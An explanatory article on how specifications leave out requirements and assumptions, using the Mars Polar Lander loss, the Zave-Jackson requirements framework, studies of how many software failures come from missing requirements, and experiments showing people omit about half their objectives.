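# Can AI assistants help people find what their specifications leave out?

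## What does it mean for a specification to leave something out?

A specification is a written statement of what a system, a plan or an AI model should do. It leaves something out when it fails to state a result that people want, a fact about the surroundings that the result depends on, or a standard by which people will judge the result. Omissions are hard to see because an incomplete specification usually reads like a complete one. Researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve in the world, have studied omissions for decades, and researchers now test whether AI assistants can find them.

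### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Its radio contact with Earth ended on schedule as it turned to enter the atmosphere, and contact never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software probably treated a brief false signal as a landing and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground.

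The signal came from magnetic sensors, one on each of the three legs, that detected contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and that movement could make a sensor briefly signal a touchdown. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing. In the tests that JPL describes, the false signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings, a signal shorter than 10 never did, and whether one in between did depended on its timing.

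The software stored the result without acting on it. At 40 metres, when the radar gave the cue to start using the sensors, the software checked them and marked as broken any that were reading "touchdown" at that moment. By then the false signal had died away, so the sensor would have passed the check, but the touchdown reading from a minute earlier would still have been in memory. With the engines off, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

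Nobody can check this account against the flight, because the lander sent no data during its descent, and the board considered six other failure modes plausible. But the software fault is certain. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of the next lander, built for 2001, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal lasting 25 milliseconds or more.

Engineers had tried to guard against this. A system-level requirement from September 1996 allowed the software to use the sensor data only in the last 12 metres of the descent, a limit they later raised to 40. They meant the requirement to screen out broken sensors and stray signals, but its text mentioned neither. When they carried the touchdown requirements over into the software requirements specification, they copied everything except that sentence, so the programmers and testers worked from a document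 that mentioned neither the danger nor the safeguard.

### Assumptions, specifications and requirements

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), published almost three years before the landing, gives a precise way to describe such a failure. Its starting point, as Zave later put it, is that requirements are about the environment and nothing else. The lander's mission needed a craft standing intact on Mars, and the state of a variable in its computer mattered only as a means to that.

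The definitions, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* restates for students, turn on grammatical mood. A requirement (R) is in the optative, the mood of wishes: it describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. A domain assumption (K, for knowledge) is in the indicative, the mood of facts, and describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. A specification (S) is again a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives the relation between them in its usual short form:

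K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that what stands on its left implies what stands on its right. If the world is as K describes it and the machine behaves as S prescribes, then R must come true. For the lander, in simplified form:

- R: the engines run until a leg touches the ground.
- S: from 40 metres down, stop the engines once any sensor that has passed its check has given two touchdown readings in a row.
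- K: a sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row only when its leg is on the ground.

The implication holds with this K, but this K is false, and nobody had written it down. If we replace it with the true statement, that an unfolding leg can also produce two such readings, S no longer implies R, though the code can still meet S. The software specification had four clauses on touchdown, covering how often to read the sensors, checking with or without the landing signal enabled, when to mark a sensor as bad, and how many readings make a landing. None specified when the two readings had to occur, so a program that stored a pair from 1,500 metres up met every clause.

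The lost sentence would have repaired the implication, given one more assumption: that the false signals are over before the lander reaches 40 metres. That assumption was true, since the legs finished unfolding about a minute earlier. Even a good safeguard, then, depends on facts about the surroundings. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) illustrates this with the doors of a train, where the software's rule secures the wanted result only if the sensor and the actuator behave as the engineers assume.

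A gap in R is harder to catch, because the formula takes R as given. The project's managers had decided to fund only work that directly helped the lander land safely, so they left out telemetry for the descent. A specification could have implied every requirement on the project's list, but the list lacked one that the wider Mars program needed, that a lost lander should leave some clue to the cause. JPL's board called the decision defensible for the project and indefensible for the program. The managers left telemetry out knowingly, but a proof of K, S ⊢ R would have looked the same if nobody had thought of it.

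*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) quotes Zave and Jackson's conditions for considering requirements work finished. They include a proof that an implementation of S will satisfy R and a proof that S is consistent with itself and with the environment. Neither proof can establish that R lists everything people want. But anyone who attempts the first proof has to write down the assumptions it rests on, which helps make K more complete. If someone had written down the lander's assumption about its sensors, an engineer who had watched a leg test could have objected to it.

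### Omissions and other defects

An ambiguous statement is in the text, but readers can interpret it in more than one way. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development* gives the example of a meeting scheduler, where what the program must record depends on whether "participation" means attending the whole meeting, attending part of it or joining remotely. The lander's lost sentence may also have been ambiguous. It barred "use" of the sensor data above a certain height, and a programmer could reasonably have thought that reading and storing the data did not count as use.

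Statements contradict each other when no system could satisfy them all. The lander's requirements came close to this. They called for reading the sensors from before atmospheric entry, to keep the load on the processor constant, but not using the data until the end. A program can do both by reading the values and discarding them until then. If the second sentence had also forbidden reading the sensors, the requirements would have contradicted each other, and a careful reader could have found the contradiction from the text alone.

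In a coding error, the specification is right and the program departs from it. The same lander had such a fault. Its software had to switch to a backup receiver if no command arrived from Earth for a set time. But after landing, the timer could start only once a command had arrived, so with a broken receiver it would never have started. JPL found the timer's requirements very similar to those of other planetary missions and attributed the fault to the logic design. Work on Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost ten weeks before the lander, also departed from its specification. In *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young told the House Science Committee that the contractor, Lockheed Martin, had supplied navigation data in English units where the specification called for metric ones.

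Investigators do not always agree on which label fits. The board's summary of failure modes says the software "was not properly implemented", and Prokop's *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), a NASA study of 47 incidents, describes the lander's fault in nearly the same words. The board's detailed chapter on flight software emphasizes the missing sentence instead. So does NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), which reports that neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to verify immunity to transient signals. Both descriptions are defensible, because the code violated the system requirements but met the software specification, which was incomplete. Anyone who counts failures by cause has to choose which of these two documents to judge the code against.

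### Who has the missing knowledge

Sometimes the person writing a specification knows what is missing but does not say it. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge. Some of it is hard to put into words, and some seems too obvious to mention. The engineers who set the 12-metre limit had stray signals in mind but wrote down only a height. Someone who asked them what the limit was for could have learned the rest in a minute. Interviews and prompts are the natural way to fill gaps like this.

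In other cases a colleague knows. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, on 30 June, engineers went through the touchdown code together in a formal review, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. Questioning the programmers harder would have achieved nothing, because they had never heard of the signal. They needed the sensor engineer in the room, or the test results on the table. (JPL's account is a little uneven here. It has the signal as something the project understood, and elsewhere has the software designers and systems engineers unaware of it. Both can be true if the knowledge stayed with the people who tested the legs.)

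Sometimes a specification leaves something out because nobody knows it yet. In 1965 the Gemini 3 capsule landed 84 kilometres short because it generated less lift than engineers had calculated from wind-tunnel tests. In 1998 a Delta III rocket developed a rolling oscillation, four times a second, that its designers had not anticipated. The control software did not correct it, and range safety officers destroyed the rocket 70 seconds into its flight. No interview would have revealed either fact. Experiments can help, such as more wind-tunnel work, simulation, or tests that feed a system unusual inputs to see what it does.

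Gaps that nobody has noticed are called unknown unknowns. Prokop reserves the term for knowledge that people gained only in hindsight and could not have gained earlier with reasonable effort. He admits that this judgement is subjective, because engineers with unlimited resources might have foreseen every one of these incidents. Whether a gap counts as an unknown unknown therefore depends on the budget for finding it. In machine learning, the term has a narrower meaning, an error that a model makes with high confidence. People also find some gaps by luck. The lander's fault came to light when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines cut out anyway.

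### Completeness, inside and outside the text

Requirements engineers distinguish two senses in which a specification can be complete. It is internally complete when it has no "to be determined" entries and defines every input and function it refers to. A reader can check this with the document alone. It is externally complete when it leaves out nothing relevant in the world. To check this, the reader needs an external reference, a source outside the specification to compare it with, such as interview transcripts, higher-level requirements, checklists, records of past failures, or a domain model, which is a map of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research, finds that checking requirements for completeness depends heavily on knowledge of the field.

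The lander's four touchdown clauses had no obvious gaps. A line-by-line comparison with the system requirements would have exposed the lost sentence but not the false signal, which the system requirements did not mention either. A reviewer needed the results of the leg test to find that. Each source reveals only the gaps that it covers. People can improve external completeness but never certify it, because they cannot be sure that they have found every relevant source or that the sources are themselves complete.

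Tests based on a specification can't be relied on to reveal what it leaves out. Prokop asks how a team that tests software only against its requirements, or against the existing code, could ever discover missing code. The lander's testers tried a sensor stuck permanently on "touchdown", and the software handled it correctly. This gave the engineers some confidence in the software, although it would fail if a sensor stuck for a fortieth of a second.

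A danger can go unaddressed even after someone names it. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL gathered more than 50 technical experts to draw up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Before the lander reached Mars, they listed a premature touchdown signal among those causes. Lockheed Martin then described the software's design and testing to them, and JPL records that the description left them with no concerns. They had identified the right danger but dismissed it because of what the software was meant to do.

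An AI reviewer would face the same conditions. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it follow instructions and answer questions in ordinary language. Its training gives it a general external reference that includes much of what engineers have published about noisy sensors. An unpublished leg test from June 1997 would be missing from that reference unless someone supplied the record.

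Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer, human or AI, finds omissions. Recall is the share of the real omissions that the reviewer flags, and precision is the share of the flags that are real omissions. Suppose a specification has 20 omissions, and a reviewer raises 30 flags, of which 12 each identify a different omission. Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and precision is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Another reviewer who raised 200 flags and found 18 of the omissions would have a recall of 90% and a precision of 9%, and somebody would have to read through 182 false alarms. Anyone can calculate precision by checking the flags, but calculating recall requires the total number of omissions, which nobody knows outside an experiment.

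## How many software failures come from missing requirements?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have sorted spacecraft fault reports, accident histories and product recalls by cause. The share they attribute to missing or inadequate requirements ranges from 4% to nearly half. In the most careful of these studies, which covered spacecraft from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it was a fifth to a quarter of the faults that engineers fixed in flight software. Much of the variation comes from how researchers chose and classified their cases, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which cases it covers.

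### The claim that bugs hardly matter

Many software engineers believe that bad requirements cause most serious software failures and that coding errors cause few. The summary of *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report, attributes "only a tiny proportion" of failures to bugs, meaning coding errors, and by far the largest class to errors in eliciting, recording and analysing requirements.

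The only data the National Research Council committee offers is a figure of 3% in its first chapter, taken from a study of fatal accidents in the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). The committee cites nothing for its claim about requirements, and remarks only that software engineers know it well. In a later chapter, the committee says, again without data, that unstated or violated assumptions about a system's surroundings cause failures far more often than coding errors do.

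MacKenzie's figure cannot support all this. Most software failures kill nobody, and fatal accidents may have different causes from the rest. An outline of MacKenzie's 1994 article on computer-related deaths, by the blogger yabrielus (2018), has headings for physical causes, software error and human-computer interaction, but none for requirements. If the book sorts accidents the same way, the other 97% include those caused by broken hardware and confused operators, and the share due to missing requirements is unknown. The committee also uses two different denominators. In the first chapter the 3% is a share of failures due to software developers' mistakes, while the "tiny proportion" in the summary is a share of all failures.

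The committee acknowledged that it had found hardly any information on the most basic questions about software dependability, and that the few published analyses came mostly from academics who worked from secondary sources. It also made an exception for security, where the overwhelming majority of reported vulnerabilities are flaws in the code.

Other figures are no more reliable. The tutorial *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* quotes Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which in 1995 named inadequate specification as the primary cause of 15 of 34 incidents (44%). But an inadequate specification may be wrong or vague without being incomplete. The same tutorial quotes a document about writing specifications with SpecTRM, in which a firm called Safeware Engineering traced "almost all" software-related accidents of the previous 20 years to flaws in requirements.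 A NASA magazine article (2013) traces most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of some function or interface, rather than to coding errors, but engineers can misunderstand a requirement that is written down.

### Faults on spacecraft

Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at JPL, made one of the first systematic counts in 1993. She took 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo probes and picked out those with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. The blog post *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (acolyer, 2017) describes her method as asking "why" three times: what was wrong in the program, what human error had put it there, and what flaw in the project's methods had made that error likely.

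The number of failures attributed to missing requirements depends on how far back a researcher traces each error, because many that look like faulty code began with a missing requirement. About half of the safety-related errors in the programs were behavioural faults, in which a function existed but did the wrong thing (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo). In others, the software failed to perform an operation it should have, often a check that incoming data made sense. Lutz found that the human error behind these faults was usually a failure to recognize or understand the requirements. Missing requirements figured in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind.

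"Nearly half" is a share of the errors that involved recognizing requirements, not of all 209. acolyer doesn't say how many errors that was, so we can't calculate an overall percentage. Lutz's comparison of safety-related errors with less dangerous ones may be more useful. The safety-related errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, while the others more often began in the design. If that holds generally, omissions account for a larger share of the harm than of the errors.

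A decade later, Lutz and her JPL colleague Inés Carmen Mikulski worked from a better record, the anomaly reports that JPL's engineers file when a spacecraft does something unexpected. Each report also describes the analysis and the fix. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) studied 463 reports from the testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers and nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. They sorted each report by when the anomaly happened, what triggered it, what engineers changed in response, and what kind of change it was.

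The researchers counted an anomaly as a missing or incomplete requirement, resolved in software, when it revealed something the software ought to do and engineers changed the flight software to do it. They did not count planned upgrades, such as new software for arrival at a planet. In testing, 46 of the 218 reports that led to changes in flight software (21%) met this definition. In one of them, a component had to wait until a motor finished its first movement, but no requirement covered this. In flight, the count was 11 out of 44 (25%).

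This procedure is sounder than most because each researcher classified every report separately before the two settled their differences. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, by Lutz and Mikulski, describes the process for an earlier version of the data. The testing figure was then 35 out of 160, or 22%, so it hardly changed as more reports were added. The flight figure is much less certain because it is based on 44 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 39%.

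Both shares, 21% and 25%, also leave out every report that did not lead to a change in flight software, so they cover only anomalies serious enough, or simple enough, for engineers to have changed the software. The 46 cases are 10% of all 463 testing reports, and the 11 are 6% of the 189 critical reports from flight. Lutz and Mikulski also identified three other groups. In one, engineers met a new requirement by changing an operating procedure. In the other two, the software was right but people had misunderstood its purpose, and engineers either corrected the documents or changed nothing. Adding these groups brings the totals to 80 testing reports (17%) and 25 flight reports (13%). These lower percentages better measure how often an anomaly comes from a gap in the requirements or a misunderstanding.

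Four of the 11 flight cases are weak examples of omissions. In these, hardware had failed or worn, and engineers wrote a new software requirement to compensate, for instance when a damaged solar array could not deploy properly. Engineers do this routinely because, according to the NASA article, software is usually the only thing they can still fix once a spacecraft has been built. The original specification may have been sensible for a spacecraft with an undamaged array. The other seven cases are better examples of things nobody had thought to specify. In one, a spacecraft had trouble working out its position because a burst of debris had temporarily blinded it.

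### Fifty-five failures in hindsight

Lorraine Prokop's collection of software incidents later grew from 47 cases to 55. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers the years 1962 to 2023 and includes six well-known medical and commercial failures alongside the aerospace ones. Over two years, two NASA teams gathered every incident they could document in which software behaved unexpectedly and somebody, in hindsight, might have written it differently. They then answered yes-or-no questions about each, including whether adding code could have averted the problem. They said yes for 22 incidents, or 40%.

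They also asked whether the incident was an ordinary programming error, such as a mistyped keyword or two processes interfering with each other. Ten of the 55 incidents in Prokop's list were (18%), although her abstract gives 16%. Only one incident, a failure of Amazon's cloud service in 2020, involved both missing code and a programming error. That leaves 24 incidents that involved neither. They include wrong data, such as the misconfigured switch that sent an Apollo 10 spacecraft tumbling, and bad commands from the ground. People who argue that requirements must be the main problem because coding errors are rare overlook these 24 incidents.

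Prokop hesitates to equate missing code with missing requirements. Her example is the first deployment of the F-22 fighter in 2007, when the aircraft's computers crashed as it crossed the International Date Line and the pilots lost navigation and communication. A requirement that calculations consider the date line might have prevented the error, but a test under realistic flying conditions might have been a better way to catch it. She thinks requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these failures.

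Everyone presumably wanted the F-22's navigation to work wherever the aircraft flew, so the requirement was there, at least in people's minds. But the engineers had not provided for the date line, a fact about the aircraft's surroundings. In Zave and Jackson's vocabulary, that is a gap in the domain assumptions. The failure therefore counts as an omission in the broad sense, which includes such assumptions, even if no reasonable customer would have asked for the date line by name.

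The teams also judged whether each project could reasonably have known of the problem in advance. They decided that it could not in nine incidents (16%), all of which are among the 22 with missing code. That leaves 13 failures, or 24% of all the incidents, that extra code would have prevented and that engineers might have foreseen. This is close to what Lutz and Mikulski found, but the methods differ so much that the agreement may be luck. The judgements are also open to dispute. The nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after the software reacted to a faulty sensor in a way that nobody had anticipated. Another panel could easily decide that engineers should plan for a faulty sensor.

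### Recalled medical devices

The lowest figures come from medicine. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn examined 383 software-related recalls from 1983 to 1997 in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. They could identify the type of fault in 342 of them. Logic errors made up 43% and calculation errors 24%. Requirements accounted for 4%, and a separate class called omission for 3%.

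This result may understate the role of missing requirements, because Wallace and Kuhn had only the database's brief descriptions of problem and cause, and no access to the manufacturers. They give the example of a device that misbehaves when two events reach their limits at the same moment. Perhaps nobody had specified what should happen then, or the designers had overlooked the combination, or a programmer had made a slip. The cause is seldom clear from the recall record, so they classified most such cases as logic faults because the failure appeared in the logic.

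The 7% for requirements and omission together is therefore close to a minimum. If every logic fault had begun as a gap in the requirements, which is very unlikely, the share would be 50%. Some calculation faults may also have begun that way, such as software that could not cope with electrical noise or a disconnected wire. None of the faults in Wallace and Kuhn's recalls had killed or seriously injured anyone, so the data leave out the worst accidents.

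The National Research Council cites an FDA study of 242 software recalls between 1992 and 1998, in which 192, almost 80%, came from defects that manufacturers had introduced during software maintenance. Wallace and Kuhn, whose data overlap with those years and include many of the same recalls, put only 6% in the category for the impact of changes. Both figures can be right, because the FDA recorded when a defect got into the software, while Wallace and Kuhn recorded what type of defect it was.

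More recent data do not answer the question either. Chen, Teng and colleagues' *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* examined 162 recalls among the 878 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by March 2024. Software design was the leading cause, with 68 recalls (42%). Manufacturers were still investigating another 37 (23%), and device design accounted for 13 (8%). The list of root causes has no entry for requirements or for coding errors as such, so a missing requirement and a programmer's slip would probably both be classed as software design. The diagnoses also come mainly from the manufacturers, and the FDA checks that their reasoning makes sense.

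### One accident, several labels

In one of the best-known software disasters, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Prokop classes the case as a programming error and not as missing code, with good reason. The machine could deliver the wrong beam when an operator edited the settings quickly, because tasks that shared data were not properly synchronized. However, an earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that prevented such an overdose, while the Therac-25 relied on software. A requirement for an independent check on the beam could have protected the patients from any programming mistake.

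Researchers disagree in a similar way about Ariane 5, the European rocket that was destroyed on its first flight in 1996. Its navigation software tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. Prokop calls this a programming error too. The National Research Council treats it as a failed assumption about the software's environment, because the software had worked dependably on Ariane 4 but relied on conditions that no longer held on Ariane 5. Prokop again answers no to the question about missing code, although somebody could surely have added code to check for oversized numbers.

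Disagreements about whether a failure came from a missing requirement are hard to avoid, because after any failure someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. A rounding error in the battery's software had grown the longer the system ran. This looks like a programming error, and Prokop lists it as one, but someone else could argue that the specification should have stated how accurate the clock had to remain after days without a restart. If "missing requirement" can describe every failure, the label doesn't help explain why any particular failure happened.

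One remedy is to ask what people knew at the time. Lutz and Mikulski come closest to this, using reports that engineers wrote while they were dealing with the problem. Prokop's teams tried to do the same by judging what a project could have known, but they often had to do so decades later. The published investigations may not help them. In a study of spacecraft accidents, Leveson found that several official investigations implicated the software without examining how engineers had developed it, so readers can't tell whether a requirement was missing or a programmer ignored it.

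Although hindsight inflates the count of missing requirements, some go uncounted because users are blamed instead. The operator is an easy suspect when software follows its specification and someone still gets hurt. The National Research Council describes a radiotherapy system in Panama that accepted invalid data without any warning. Patients received overdoses, and the therapists who entered the data were later tried for criminal negligence. A table of causes could list this accident as an operator's mistake. Prokop, who lists it under the name of the manufacturer, Multidata, marks it as neither missing code nor a programming error, though a missing warning sounds very much like missing code.

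### What testing leaves behind

Tests based on a specification catch coding errors far better than omissions, so they change the mix of faults before anyone uses the system. Suppose a program starts with 80 coding errors and 20 omissions, and testing removes 90% of the coding errors but only 10% of the omissions. Eight coding errors and 18 omissions remain, so omissions have risen from 20% of the faults to 69%. If omissions cause most of a finished system's failures, this may be because testing removed most of the coding errors.

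If testing removed coding errors much faster than omissions, missing requirements should account for a larger share of problems in flight than in testing. In Lutz and Mikulski's data, the share rises from 21% in testing to 25% in flight, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the two figures come from different spacecraft and the flight reports include only critical anomalies. The testing reports come from integration and system tests, by which time programmers had presumably fixed most of their simpler mistakes.

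Formal verification is a stronger check, in which programmers write a mathematical proof that their code meets its specification and a computer checks every step. If the proof and the tools are sound, the code cannot depart from the specification, so any remaining failure must come from something else. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate data across several computers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors, and spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement.

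They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. Each bug came from a false assumption. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, and a lost update never reached the users of the other server. Verdi's server was written as if every request would arrive in one piece, and it crashed when it received only part of one. In Zave and Jackson's notation, a computer had confirmed that K and S imply R, but K, the assumptions about the environment, was false.

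Still, not all 16 bugs should count as omissions. Forgetting that a request can arrive in pieces, for example, is a familiar programming mistake, and it occurred in code that nobody had verified. Only two bugs concerned the specifications themselves. One was in IronFleet's specification, which did not guarantee that the system would carry out a request only once if the network delivered it twice. The number of omissions therefore ranges from 2 of the 16 bugs under the strictest definition to all 16 under the loosest.

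The sample is small, and the three systems are research prototypes. But Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature, unverified systems, and many of those were in the protocols. Ordinary design and coding errors seem to be plentiful until someone makes a great effort to remove them. Testing can also find faults that survive proof. Tests that the researchers aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

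A formal specification alone gives much less protection than a proof about the code. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification, but programmers still make mistakes when they implement it. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, attributes such bugs to the assumptions of the people or language models that write the code. It adds that formal specifications are seldom complete, and that Raft's covers only the core of the protocol.

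### The counts side by side

None of these counts shows that missing requirements cause most software failures. Coding errors are more common than the National Academies' 3% suggests, at least outside fatal accidents. The percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Source | Cases | Rule for sorting | Missing requirements | Coding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
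| MacKenzie, cited by the National Research Council | Fatal accidents | Probably physical cause, software error or human-computer interaction | No such class | 3% |
| Lutz, summarized by acolyer | 209 safety-related errors from spacecraft testing | The program fault, the human error behind it, and the process flaw behind that | Nearly half of the errors that involved recognizing requirements | No overall share |
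| Lutz and Mikulski, testing | 218 anomalies that engineers fixed in flight software | The anomaly led to a new software requirement | 46 (21%) | No separate count |
| Lutz and Mikulski, flight | 44 critical anomalies that engineers fixed in flight software | The same | 11 (25%) | No separate count |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly in aerospace | Added code could have averted the problem | 22 (40%), of which 13 were reasonably foreseeable | 10 (18%) |
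| Wallace and Kuhn | 342 recalls of medical devices | Type of fault at the point of failure | Requirements 4%, omission 3% | Calculation 24%; logic, at 43%, mixes both kinds |
| Chen and colleagues | 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices | Mainly the manufacturer's diagnosis, in the FDA's categories | No such class | No such class |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 16 bugs in three verified systems | Location of the bug | 2 in specifications; all 16 involved a false assumption | None in the verified protocols |

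## Why do people leave out goals they care about?

People leave out goals they care about mainly because they consider too few kinds of goal and stop looking too soon. In experiments by the decision researchers Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney, business students who listed what they wanted from a school or a job left out about half of the goals they later marked as relevant. Readers also rarely notice what is missing from a list that looks complete. People form some of their standards only when they see a result, so they cannot list those beforehand.

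### What students forgot to list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, used the same basic procedure in three studies. They use "objective" to mean anything a person wants a decision to achieve, so it is equivalent to a requirement. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision, such as choosing a business school. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, including "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and ticked the ones that were relevant to them. Then they matched their own entries to the ticked ones. A ticked objective with no match counted as an omission.

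| Decision | People with usable answers | Items on master list | Ticked (average) | Already listed | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, full-time students | 62 | 28 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, executives studying at weekends | 70 | 31 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 29 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The paper's abstract puts the omissions at "nearly half", but in all three studies the average was slightly more than half.

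The internship students had the best chance of writing a complete list. They were looking for internships, they had a week to think, and the researchers sent them a reminder and encouraged them to consult other people. They still omitted as large a share of their objectives as the others did, so haste can't be the main explanation. Laziness doesn't explain the omissions well either. If some people had made no effort, those with the shortest lists should have recognized the most extra objectives on the master list, but among the full-time students the correlation went slightly the other way.

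Many of the omitted objectives were important. Among the full-time students, 71% left out at least one of their top five objectives, and 10% left out the most important one. Among the executives, the figures were 79% and 35%. The internship students rated every objective they had ticked from 1 to 9. The ones they had omitted from their own lists averaged 6.8, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

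The researchers' description of the omitted objectives as "almost as important" is fair for those ratings, but the rankings are more mixed. Omissions made up 56% of the objectives the full-time students ticked, but only about 40% of their top ten and 28% of their top five. People do tend to think of their most important objectives first, though not reliably.

Keeney found something similar at the disk-drive manufacturer Seagate, which in the mid-1990s was building a software business out of about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 of its executives for about an hour each. He asked what they hoped the new company would achieve, prompted them about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers, and sent each of them a written list to correct. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14, or 36%. Only seven of the 12 had named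 significant profits as an objective. The other five presumably cared about profits too, and some may have thought the goal too obvious to mention, which would make it a case of tacit knowledge.

The Seagate case is weaker evidence than the three studies. The managers agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but they didn't tick the objectives one by one. The 36% therefore measures how much of a group's list one member can supply, and that member may never have had some of the other goals.

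### Do people endorse whatever they are shown?

The obvious objection to these studies is that ticking a box takes no effort. A student may tick "allows me to meet interesting people" because it sounds sensible, even though it would never have affected their choice of internship. If many ticks were like that, the figures greatly overestimate how much the students had forgotten.

Bond and colleagues had several answers. The participants were anonymous, so they had little reason to try to look thorough. The researchers waited a week before asking the executives for rankings, by which time the executives would have had trouble remembering which objectives were their own. In the internship study, the researchers added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", to the list that students rated, and it scored only 2.9 out of 9. Participants also left about half of each master list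 unticked, so they were not agreeing to everything.

None of this tests how accurately people ticked objectives on the master list. The bogus objective was never on that list, so we don't know how many students would have ticked it there. The week's delay made the rankings more trustworthy, but the executives had ticked their objectives before it. Participants also weren't fully anonymous, since the researchers emailed them individual lists in two of the three studies.

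The best evidence that the omissions mattered comes from a different item, "helps me improve my communication skills", which the researchers added to everyone's rating list. Only five students had ticked it a few days earlier, yet it scored 4.7 on average, so students evidently give middling scores even to items they passed over. The omitted objectives scored much higher, at 6.8.

The size of the shortfall also depends on the master list, because a longer or more finely divided list gives people more to tick. But the matching made people's own lists look more complete than they were. One student, for example, matched having "a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to the chance to interact with senior managers. So "about half" applies to these lists and these decisions, and the fraction missing from a software specification could be different.

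A later experiment addresses the objection more directly, because participants wrote the added objectives in their own words and weren't just agreeing with somebody else's. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 20 doctoral students what they wanted from a dissertation topic. Before showing them any master list, the researchers gave them a second page with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and invited them to add more. The students had listed 7.25 objectives on average and added another 4.5. A week later, those who had added any rated the importance of their additions at 7.3 out of 9 on average, against 7.7 for their first entries.

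Thinking about a goal might make it seem more important than it was. The researchers also acknowledge in the 2008 paper having no direct evidence that omitting objectives leads to worse decisions.

### Thinking too narrowly and too shallowly

The 2010 paper proposes two reasons why people leave out goals. They may think too narrowly, considering only one or two kinds of goal. Someone choosing a job, for example, might think about pay and career prospects but not about where they would live. People may also think too shallowly, stopping before they have listed all their goals of the kinds they do consider.

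Some of the evidence comes from people's own explanations, though people often don't know why they forgot something. In one study, 94 students listed what mattered to them in choosing a poster. They then saw a list of 36 objectives and were asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% too shallowly. One wrote of having "closed my mind around only a few things".

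The researchers also went back to the 2008 data and sorted each master list into four categories. If thinking is narrow, a person's own entries should bunch together in some categories. In the first study, participants had listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best-covered category, where an even spread would have given 1.84. In their worst-covered category they had listed 0.58, where an even spread would have given 1.36. Some of this bunching would appear by chance, because the researchers ranked each person's categories by how many objectives they had listed in each. If you roll a fair die 24 times, one face will usually come up more often than the rest. The evidence for shallow thinking is simpler. Even in their best-covered category, people had listed far fewer objectives than they later ticked.

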